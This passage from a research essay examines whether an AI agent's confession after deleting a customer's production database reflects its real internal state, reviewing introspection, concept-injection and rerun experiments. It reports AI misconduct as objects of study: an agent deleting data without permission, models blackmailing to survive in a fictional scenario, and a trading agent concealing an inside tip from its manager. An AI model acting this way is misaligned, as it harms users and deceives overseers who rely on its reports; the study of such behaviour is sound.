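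Under this definition, computation can produce usable information. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets people read the message. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing only makes existing information easier to use. An accurate confession could do the same by describing a state that the model has already computed but the reader could not calculate.

A model may carry information that it fails to put into words. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model answered at chance. The released version of the model, however, was right 89.6 per cent of the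 time.

The amount of usable information also depends on the reader. A business owner who can't follow a list of tool calls would learn something from almost any accurate summary, including a confession that just restates the log in plain English. An engineer would learn less from it, and a laboratory with the weights and a reliable probe might learn nothing. So a positive value doesn't by itself show that the model reported its internal state. To test that, V should include at least one other capable model that has read the same log. This brings the measure close to Song and colleagues' proposed definition of introspection.

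Some readers would predict better if they ignored confessions. Xu and colleagues' measure never falls below zero on average because they assume that a predictor can always disregard what it is given, but people don't always manage this. The investigator who moved from 80 to 92 per cent after a confession in a warned run will make worse predictions over many such runs than one who stayed at 80. Even for the best available predictor, a single confession can mislead. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the version of the measure for individual cases can be negative, which means that the predictor would have done better without the input.

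### Changing the state and keeping the words

A researcher can also test what a confession depends on, rather than what it lets someone predict. To do this, they replay a saved run with every token held fixed, change the activations at the moment of the act, and check whether the probabilities of the possible confessions change. If the strong form of the plausible-text view is right, those probabilities will stay the same.

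Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires this kind of dependence for introspection, much as Comșa and Shanahan do, and calls it grounding. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" would fail this requirement if it wrote that only because its developers had trained it to.

The causal test also gets around the problem of the complete log. In ordinary use, the tokens fix the state, so no two runs have the same text and different states. The experimenter creates such a pair by intervening. If a coin toss decides whether to alter the state, then S varies while L stays the same, and I(C; S | L) can be above zero again. The likelihood ratio has a causal counterpart as well:

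P(C | L, do(S)) / P(C | L, do(not S))

Here do(S) means that the experimenter induced the state, rather than finding runs in which it occurred on its own. In the warning example, this ratio would be 1 because only the warning affects the confession.

The confession has to change in a way that matches what the experimenter changed in the model. If the experimenter strengthens the model's representation of the risk to production, "I knew it might reach production" should become more likely, and "I assumed it would only affect staging" less likely. If both become more likely, the experimenter may only have made the model more apologetic.

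The intervention may also change the confession without acting through the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that a good intervention must change the state and have no plausible way of producing an accurate report except through that state. Suppose someone trains a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as reckless. The training may have taught it the description along with the behaviour, in which case it would still call itself reckless if the tendency were removed.

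In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) check for this by comparing a model's reports on values that arose naturally with its reports on values the researchers replaced. If the reports are accurate only for the natural values, the model is probably relying on something that usually accompanies them, such as the topic of the text. If they are accurate only for the replaced values, the model may be able to detect a disturbance but unable to read its normal state. The researchers accept a report as faithful only when it is accurate for both kinds of value. A confession about a real incident concerns a natural state, so a model that can report only artificial disturbances would not help there.

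A large enough push to a model's activations can change its output regardless of what the push represents. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore subtracts the effect of a control, a push built in the same way but without the content under test. In one model, a control made from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of an effect that had looked genuine. When an intervention fails to beat its control, Eftekharizadeh calls the causal link "not established". The link may still exist, because the model may carry the state in a part of the network that the intervention did not touch.

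A successful test may be weak evidence about ordinary confessions if the artificial change was much larger than anything that happens in normal use. In the experiment with the nine sentences, Rubin and colleagues got their best results by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation. A model might be able to report a change that large but not the smaller differences between a reckless deletion and an ignorant one.

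## Checking that there was a fact to confess

To estimate a likelihood ratio, we need some runs in which the model was in the state it confesses to. If that state is an intention, there may be no such runs. The PocketOS agent wrote "I decided to do it on my own", which implies that it made a decision before the deletion. But the model may not have decided anything by then, and the deletion may just have been the command that the software happened to sample.

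Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of taking a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed. The paper is about claims that language models deceive people, but a confession of intent can lead to the same mistake.

### Secret choices

Shkolnikov ran a guessing game on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and ended, "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The test software inserted the reply "DONE" itself, followed by some yes-or-no questions and their answers. At several points, it copied the conversation, added a question to the copy asking which option the model had chosen, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of the ten answers.

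The answers spread across the ten options. Every game that reached a given point had the same tokens, and the same tokens produce the same internal state, apart from rounding. So if one copy answers 3 and another answers 7, they can't have held different secrets beforehand. The difference arose when the software sampled the answer. "DONE" isn't evidence of a choice either, since the prompt required that word whatever the model did.

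This argument doesn't rule out that the model settles on option 7 every time it sees this prompt, in which case all the copies would share a real choice. But if the model could report that choice, it would nearly always answer 7. Finding a choice that it held but could not report would require searching its activations.

Both models reported a secret choice reliably when the prompt specified one. In a second version of the game, the system prompt added, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," and the models put about 99.9 per cent of the probability on option 8. Each option also had a two-digit value, and when Shkolnikov asked for the value instead of the option's number, both models gave the right one in all 160 cases.

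Shkolnikov also had the software draw a choice from the model's own probabilities and add it to the conversation. After that, the model's preferred answer matched the drawn choice in about 99 per cent of the copies, although the choice had not existed before the draw. Likewise, once an agent's command is in the context, the model will treat it as something it chose, whichever command was drawn.

Shanahan and colleagues had made the basic point in 2023 with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot that regenerates its final answer sometimes names a different object. They describe every object that fits the chatbot's answers so far as still possible, and each new answer rules some out. Shkolnikov added a comparison with a secret that does exist. Without it, the changing answers could have meant that the model had chosen an object but was bad at remembering it.

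Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn the idea into a proof. Suppose a model is hosting a game of Hangman and two words still fit the board. The player guesses a letter that is in only one of them. The right reply depends on which word is the secret, but a model whose only input is the public conversation has the same probabilities for its reply in both cases, so it isn't guaranteed to reply correctly. The proof assumes that the secret could differ between two games with the same transcript, so it doesn't cover a model that always picks "apple", which is the same exception as always settling on option 7.

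They also tested models by copying a game partway through. One copy had to reveal the secret word, and each of the others had to say whether a different word that fitted was the secret. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, sometimes confirming several words and sometimes denying the one they had just revealed. Agents became consistent when they could keep private notes between turns, and keeping the full reasoning trace also works in principle. So if a model retains its traces, a choice it wrote there before acting is a fact that a later confession can report correctly.

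### When the answer keeps changing

The same reasoning changes the meaning of an earlier result. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model which item it had selected. In the number game, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns and DeepSeek-V3.1's on 38 per cent. Nearly every model changed its answer at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues treated the answers as measurements of the model's internal belief and concluded that the belief drifts.

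Shkolnikov argues that the models had no belief that could drift. On his account, each new turn changed the context, so the model was in a different internal state each time it was asked about the secret, and it answered differently. This is consistent with the setup used by Luo and colleagues, who set the temperature to zero for models such as GPT-4o, which largely rules out random sampling as the cause. In Shkolnikov's own games, answers to repeated questions changed in a similar way when no choice existed, but hardly changed when the prompt contained one. Luo and colleagues also report that the answers stop shifting when the model has its target in the context, so the dispute is mostly about what to call the result. Shkolnikov's account is simpler, although he tested it on different models.

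GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another, according to the model that Luo and colleagues used as a judge, even though the item GPT-4o named kept changing. A confession may likewise stay consistent under follow-up questions when there was no fact to confess. Luo and colleagues' question came with an instruction to override earlier rules, and Shkolnikov found that this instruction changed the answers mainly in games where there was no choice to report. If a model's account of its intention changes with the phrasing of the question, that is some reason to suspect that it had no settled intention. A stable account is weaker evidence that it had one, because the model may only be repeating what the context makes obvious.

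### Stated reasons

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When the software had drawn the choice, the models gave reasons for whichever option it had drawn. In another version, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it (the option had an even number), and the models repeated that reason. Someone who saw only the explanation couldn't tell whether the model had repeated a recorded reason or produced a new one.

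The question pushed the models towards inventing a reason, since the answer had to begin "I chose index N because". A model free to reply that it had no particular reason might have done so. But people who demand an explanation for a deleted database usually push the model towards inventing a reason too.

Even a reason that the model wrote down before acting may not have caused the act. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal his affair. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and, from each sentence, regenerated the rest of the trace 100 times. Some traces included statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," and these were the easiest to get rid of. When the researchers removed such a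 statement and kept the idea from coming back later in the trace, the mix of outcomes hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means identical.

Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. If one of these models later confessed that it had blackmailed the man to survive, it could quote its own trace accurately and still be wrong about why it blackmailed him.

### What the software drew and what the model preferred

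A model can also rank one answer first and give another, because sampling is random. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the error of treating the answer a model gave as the one it preferred.

He measured this by showing the two models a 20-line equipment log and asking questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. He read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before the software drew an answer. The software sometimes drew the false answer even when the model had given the true one a higher probability. In the cases where the software could draw the false answer, about one answer in five was false. Some of those may have been ordinary miscounts, where the model gave the false answer the higher probability.

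The false answer was available in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the rest, the sampling rule had removed it. Many sampling rules discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A common setting, top-p of 0.95, adds tokens in order of likelihood until their combined probability reaches 95 per cent, and discards the others. If "Yes" has a probability of 97 per cent, "No" can never be drawn. If the one-in-five rate holds for each model, false answers made up roughly 5 per cent of Gemma's total and 1 per cent of Qwen's.

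The sampling rule can therefore misleadingly produce an act that the model ranked low, or hide a substantial tendency by cutting off the answer that would have shown it. Shkolnikov also replaced the model's draw with a coin toss between the two answers, and the resulting answer was false about 53 per cent of the time. A coin toss was bound to give a result near half, but the test shows that a transcript can contain a false statement that neither preference nor deceit produced.

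These small probabilities matter more for agents than for quizzes, because an agent makes many draws in a row. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a reckless command, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Once an unlucky draw starts a deletion, the rest of the command becomes much more likely because the model continues from what it has already written. If someone later asks for an explanation, "I decided to delete it" fits the context, but asking the user might have been the model's most probable action just before the deletion began.

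### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Some facts about a model's answer exist before the model states them. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such facts in five small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions in which they had to spot anachronisms, check simple logical deductions, judge whether actions were socially acceptable, or say whether sentences about sport were plausible. The prompt asked them to reason first and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

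The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgements, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most.

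Cox and colleagues then tested whether this direction in the activations affected the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations along the direction, towards the opposite answer, while it wrote its reasoning and conclusion. For every model and task, this changed answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The unrelated push also changed many answers, up to about half, as would happen if the model had started guessing. The difference between the two pushes was clearest in the two largest models.

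The reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. Asked about a sentence on the footballer Lionel Messi, one model under this treatment wrote that he was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The cause of this confabulation is known, because the researchers had pushed the model toward the answer. Confabulation wasn't the most common result in a sample of 200 changed answers: a judging model labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

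These early answers can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning on an anachronism question with a version that pointed to the wrong answer, the model switched in 52 to 78 per cent of cases. The probe may also be detecting something broader than an answer, such as whether a sentence is implausible. The researchers also kept pushing the activations while the model wrote its final answer, which may have biased that answer directly. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, which are closer to today's coding agents. In the one they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing the activations hardly changed the answers.

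The two sets of experiments are compatible. Nothing in Shkolnikov's prompt favoured one option over the other nine, so there was no choice until the software drew one. A question about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima strongly favours one answer, and every run begins with the same bias towards that answer. An intention can exist in this second sense, as an outcome that the context and the model's training have already made likely. An investigator of a real deletion needs to know how likely the deletion already was before the command.

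### Rerunning from just before the act

With a saved copy of the session, the investigator can measure this by letting the model act again from the same point.

1. Cut the copy off just before the model produced the command, and replace the real tools with fakes that return plausible results. A rerun with live credentials could delete the database again.

2. Run it at least 100 times with the original sampling settings and count what the model does. Don't set the temperature to zero, because a command that was only slightly ahead of the alternatives would then come out every time and look certain. Even if the deletion never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

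3. Where possible, read the probabilities at the token where the deletion and its alternatives part ways, before the sampling rule discards anything. Anyone running a model with public weights can do this. With commercial models it depends on the provider. Luo and colleagues could get the 20 likeliest tokens from some of theirs, but they give no probability-based result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

4. Repeat the reruns from earlier points, such as before the credential error or before the model found the access token, to see where the deletion became likely.

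5. Change the circumstance that the confession gives as the reason, and check whether the deletion becomes less frequent.

The fourth step may not reveal a single moment of decision. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added longer and longer pieces of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint. Over 40 questions, the wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence causing the change. An agent could come to delete something in the same way, and "I decided" would then describe as a single event something that had built up over many steps.

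Hidden reasoning limits this step too. If the investigator can't read the trace or restart the model partway through it, the reruns have to begin before the reasoning, and the model will reason anew in each one. The count then measures what the model tends to do from that point. In the original run, the model may have formed a plan in its trace that it doesn't form in most of the reruns.

The fifth step is the closest to a test of intent. An intention should make behaviour depend on whatever the intention is about. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trading agent that had received an inside tip, and whose manager asked whether it had. When no money depended on the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher if the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that what the manager knew affected the preference.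 But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones, so an investigator should try several phrasings.

The equivalent test for PocketOS would be to rerun the session without the credential mismatch. If the agent deletes the volume just as often, the motive given in the confession, to "fix" the mismatch, is probably wrong. Editing a tool result can cause some of Anthropic's models to lose their earlier reasoning, so the comparison runs should omit it too. Editing the reasoning itself needs more care. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from another trace had little effect on what the model eventually did, while replacements the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. If a handwritten edit doesn't change the model's action,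 that is therefore weak evidence that the reason didn't matter.

### What the spread of actions shows

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 30 of 100 reruns, asks the user in 50 and searches for documentation in 20. The model had not settled on deletion at the point where the reruns start, so a confession that it had already decided by then is probably false. It could still have decided later. If the investigator restarts the model from the end of the original trace and 98 of 100 reruns delete the volume, the model committed to deletion during the trace.

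Wide variation in how a model behaves in the same situation does not excuse the model or its developer. A 30 per cent chance of deleting a customer's data without permission is a serious defect, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention. That chance is also a fact about the model before it acted, which it could in principle report in a confession. "I was likely to do something like this" would be more accurate than "I decided to", but agents seldom say this.

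If nearly all the reruns delete the volume, the context and the model's training made the deletion almost certain before the agent acted. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls a similar pattern in reasoning traces overdetermination, where a sentence comes out much the same each time the model rewrites it. But this regularity doesn't show that the agent intended the act, since it might delete the same volume every time because a tool result wrongly labelled it as disposable.

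The spread also can't show what the model knew, since a model that knew the risk and one that didn't might delete the volume equally often. Checking the claim "I knew it might reach production" therefore requires separate evidence of what the model believed at the time.

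## Whether an earlier internal state can reach a later statement

A reader of the log can learn something new from "I knew it might reach production" only if what the model represented when it acted influences the words it writes after the deletion and the accusation. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, have a mechanism that could carry information that far.

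### How a later token reads an earlier one

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, from bottom to top. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it.

1. When the model processes a token, the layer computes two lists of numbers from that token's activations, a key and a value. The software stores both, and these stored lists are the cached state.
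2. When the model processes a later token, the same layer computes a third list, the query, from the later token's activations.
3. The layer compares the query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The better a key matches the query, the larger its weight.
4. The layer adds up the values in proportion to their weights and mixes the result into the later token's activations, which it passes to the next layer.

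In symbols, the token at position t receives

zₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over the tokens up to t.

If the PocketOS agent's model represented the volume as possibly shared with production while writing the deletion command, the keys and values at the command's tokens could carry that representation. Attention could then read it when the model later chose between "I guessed" and "I assumed", even if nothing in the log mentioned the risk.

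Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so layer 30 at a later token can read only what the model had computed at an earlier token by layer 29. Layer 30 can't use the earlier token's results from layer 60, even though they are already in memory. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, traces this limit to training, where the hardware processes all the tokens of a text at once, one layer at a time. When it reaches layer 30, no token has any results from layer 60 yet.

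nostalgebraist describes the result as a trade-off. What an early layer reads is crude, because little computation went into it, but many layers remain to work on it. What a late layer reads is highly processed, but the model has few layers left to do anything with it. A risk that the model represented halfway up the network is therefore easier to report later than a conclusion it reached near the top. No later token can read the output of the final layer at all, except through the token that the software sampled from it. Relaying information through the tokens in between doesn't help, because every step goes sideways or up. The only way back down is to write something out, since a sampled token enters the network again at the bottom. This is one reason why a written reasoning trace helps a model that must explain itself later.

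vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, summarizes a related account by Janus, another pseudonymous writer, who stresses how many routes remain. Information that has to go up m layers and across n tokens can make those moves in any order, which gives C(m+n, n) routes. That is 10 routes for three layers and two tokens, and an astronomical number for a real network. Janus concludes that it is wrong to say the architecture rules out introspection on earlier states. The argument is sound, but it shows only that access is possible. Whether training has taught a model to use any of these routes for self-reports is a question for experiments.

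The provider does not need to keep the cached state after the act. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out that it can recompute the keys and values from the tokens, which makes no difference to the model. But the recomputation uses whatever text the harness sends. If the harness has replaced the record of the deletion with a summary, the keys and values at the original tokens are gone. If the interface has removed the reasoning trace, the model recomputes its state at the command without the reasoning that led to it. In either case, even a model that could read its cached state perfectly would not find the state that produced the command.

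### Injecting a concept

To test whether models use this access, researchers change the internal state without changing the text. Lindsey introduced a method for this called concept injection. The experimenter records a model's activations on text about a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its activations on neutral text. The result is a vector that represents the concept, which the experimenter adds to the model's activations during a conversation. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one.

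*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Lindsey's study the most capable models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected injections about 20 per cent of the time. Detection was best when the injection came about two-thirds of the way up the network, and false alarms were rare. To check whether the vector simply made models say yes to everything, Lindsey also asked steered models unrelated questions to which the answer is plainly no.

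The vector stayed on while the model answered, so the model was reporting a state it was still in, whereas a confession describes a past state. Lindsey's prefilled-word test comes closer to testing reports of past states. The experimenter inserts a word that doesn't belong into the model's reply, then asks whether the model meant to say it. The model usually says it didn't. If the experimenter injected the matching concept into the model's activations beforehand, the model is more likely to accept the word as its own. The text is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the earlier activations. Lindsey concludes that some models can recall prior intentions and use them to distinguish their own words from words someone else inserted.

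This gives some support to confessions of the form "I meant to do it". But the model that accepts the word is wrong about where it came from, because the experimenter wrote it. The model seems to detect whether the word fits its earlier state, and a good fit leads it to claim an intention it never formed. The same could happen when the software samples an unlikely command. Suppose a model was considering deleting a volume and leaning against it, but the software happened to sample the delete command. The concept of deletion would have been active at the time, so the model might later write that it had decided to delete the volume.

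### Asking after the state is gone

The positive result that most closely matches a confession comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose paper grew out of vgel's blog post. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model with public weights and 64 layers. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply, a pair of empty brackets. They then removed the vector, added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text was the same with and without the injection, and the vector was no longer steering the model when it answered, so any difference in that probability had to come through the keys and values from the first turn.

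The researchers tested nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector. When they asked the question without added context, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, a change too small to notice by reading the answers. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how keys and values carry information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is therefore about 1.5 without the document and about 50 with it.

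Changing the earlier activations while keeping every word the same changed what the model was likely to say about itself. This is enough to reject the strong form of the plausible-text view, at least for this model.

The controls are good but not perfect. Answers to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But answers to four questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. The vector may therefore produce part of the effect by shifting answers the model is already unsure about.

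Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with averages ranging from below chance (50 per cent) to 84 per cent across 24 combinations of question and background text. When the prompt correctly described the injection, accuracy was between 42 and 70 per cent, depending on the background text. The best result came from a passage of meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights as when the prompt described the injection correctly, so it probably couldn't identify what they had done. In vgel's earlier tests with a "cat" vector, a prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection cut the probability of "yes" from 53 to 22 per cent.

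A prompt that improves one model's accuracy can lower another's. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 per cent accuracy with the document about keys and values. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, because the model then answered "yes" in 97 per cent of the cases where the researchers had injected nothing. Those figures imply that it answered "yes" in about 73 per cent of the cases where they had injected something. For that model and prompt, the likelihood ratio was below 1, so a "yes" was evidence against an injection.

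Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which of nine concepts they had injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of the concepts and read its highest-ranked number from a layer near the end of the network, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. With the document in the prompt, this recovered 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model picked "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time when that was the right answer and "truth" 95.6 per cent, but "cats" and "bread" less than 1 per cent. It was also biased towards some concepts, choosing "programming" in 43 per cent of all cases.

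The logit lens also showed that the tendency to say "yes" appeared at about layer 48, peaked between layers 58 and 62, where it could approach 100 per cent, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this or their other explanations. They cite a study of another model, Gemma3-27B, in which removing the activation directions linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model can thus carry information about an earlier state into its late layers and still deny it, which is a reason not to put much weight on "I didn't know" either.

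The experiment most relevant to misconduct gave the weakest result. It involved a harmful disposition, which is much closer to what a confession describes than the concept of bread is. The researchers took a version of the Qwen coding model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and built a vector from the difference between it and the original. In a second test, the misaligned version processed the first turn and the original model answered the question. Answers about the intervention moved by an average of only 2.0 and 0.8 points in the two tests, while answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by 16.6 and 11.9 points. One prompt produced a shift of 32.9 points, but the researchers don't interpret the overall result as detection.

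### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest models with public weights. They ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported a thought in 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3 to 31.7 per cent, depending on the injection layer. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of several per cent are possible. Both models were much worse at naming the concept, which Qwen got right in 13.9 per cent of answers and Llama in 12.9 per cent at the best layers.

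Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those guesses were "apple". Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas if it had partial access to the content of the injection, they should have resembled the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something unusual happened but can't tell what it was, and then fill in a likely word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice something about their own minds and confabulate the rest.

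Replacing the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept improved identification more than detection at every layer. For Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 points for identification and 11.4 for detection. Qwen's correct guesses also tended to come later in its answers than its wrong ones, perhaps because the vector took time to make the right word more likely than "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald also ran a test, on Qwen alone, in which they switched the vector off before the model began to answer. This is closer to a confession, because whatever state accompanied an act has usually passed by the time an agent confesses to it. The model reported an injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it at layer 50 or above. At those layers, much of the model's apparent success at identifying the concept had come from the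 vector pushing the concept into the answer as the model wrote it.

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim. It distinguished two ways a model could arrive at a correct "yes". The model might infer from an odd prompt that someone had injected something, or it might have direct access to its internal state and notice a disturbance without identifying it. To tell these apart, the researchers showed a steered model a conversation between a researcher and another model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model. The steered model had no evidence about this, so a "yes" could only reflect a bias towards agreeing with such claims. At many layers, it said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers, it said "yes" far more often about itself, which the researchers took as evidence of direct access.

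The researchers have since lost confidence in that interpretation because the question about the other model used a longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, which presented the exchange as "a conversation between a researcher and yourself", detection at the early layers fell to about the level for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the "yes" rate rose, though it often remained well below the rate for the model itself. Some advantage may therefore remain, but it is sensitive to wording. The result is a particular reason not to paste an old log into a new session and ask the model what it had been thinking.

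Steering also made Qwen agree with nonsense. At one of the more favourable settings, in 29 per cent of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general readiness to agree explains only part of the increase in those reports.

### Altered activations and odd prompts

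In Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection are also the only unusual trials. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that reacted to anything strange would score as well as one that detected changes to its activations. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone but opens the prompt with instructions telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept and must relate everything to it. They tested five models on 32 concepts, with 500 gaslight trials per concept. They also searched for each model's best injection settings and reran those with 250 trials per concept.

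Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9 per cent of the trials that had one and in none of the ordinary trials, much like Claude. But it also reported an injection in 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also detected real injections and mistook gaslighting for injection. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injection.

Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third possible answer, which attributed the oddness to the prompt. With one of the two wordings the researchers tried, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

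| What the experimenter did | Model answered "control" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Changed the activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers count this as a failure, because the model attributed a real injection to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. That is a fair verdict on introspection, but the answers still have some value as evidence, since the model claimed an injection 2.3 times as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt. However, the rates varied widely between concepts, and the model performed near chance with the other wording.

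Despite this objection, the finding that earlier activations can affect later statements still holds. In the Qwen experiment with the vector removed, the text was identical in both conditions, so an odd prompt can't explain the difference. But the objection does limit how we can interpret a "yes", which may mean only that something seems off. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not include a gaslight condition and leave open whether their signal would pass that test. After a real incident, the context already contains oddities such as a failed credential, a destructive command and an angry user. A model sensitive only to oddness might well write "something went wrong in my reasoning", whatever its earlier state had been.

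Singh and colleagues make a similar objection to experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers computed from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better, so success at the task may not reflect self-knowledge. When the labels couldn't be predicted from the meaning of the input, the model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

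### A state that went unreported

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) directly measures what a model's internal state adds to its report beyond the text. The study builds on work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other negative states. When they amplified this direction in models they had fine-tuned, the models became much more likely to press buttons described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights. Ferrara asked whether models can say when this direction is active.

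The models carried out 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added the pain direction, a sadness or fear direction, or one of three random directions matched for how much they disrupted the output. In a new turn, each model then had to say what had changed, choosing between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The test had two versions. In the "state" version, the model reprocessed the conversation with the direction added to the task and its own answer, but not to the question or the report. In the "text-only" version, it read the same conversation, including any odd wording the direction had caused, with no direction added. If the model names the state in the first version but not the second, the internal state has contributed information that the text did not.

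Models almost never named an injected emotion when they had failed to name it from the text alone. Ferrara collected 52,920 reports from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of the Qwen model with an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings. The tests covered 108 combinations of emotion, model, wording and strength, with 120 pairs of reports for each. In 106 combinations, the model never named the right emotion with the injected state after failing to name it from the text alone, and in the other two it did so once each. The models named pain in only one of the 36 combinations that involved it, in 4 of 120 trials with the state and 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. False alarms were below 1 per cent in both unmodified models, but a model that nearly always answers "nothing" will rarely raise one. The larger Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injection.

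Detection was slightly better in one case, at the highest strength and with a prompt that mentioned concept injection. Llama then signalled a change in 8 of 120 trials where it had signalled none from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models detect a disturbance more easily than they identify it.

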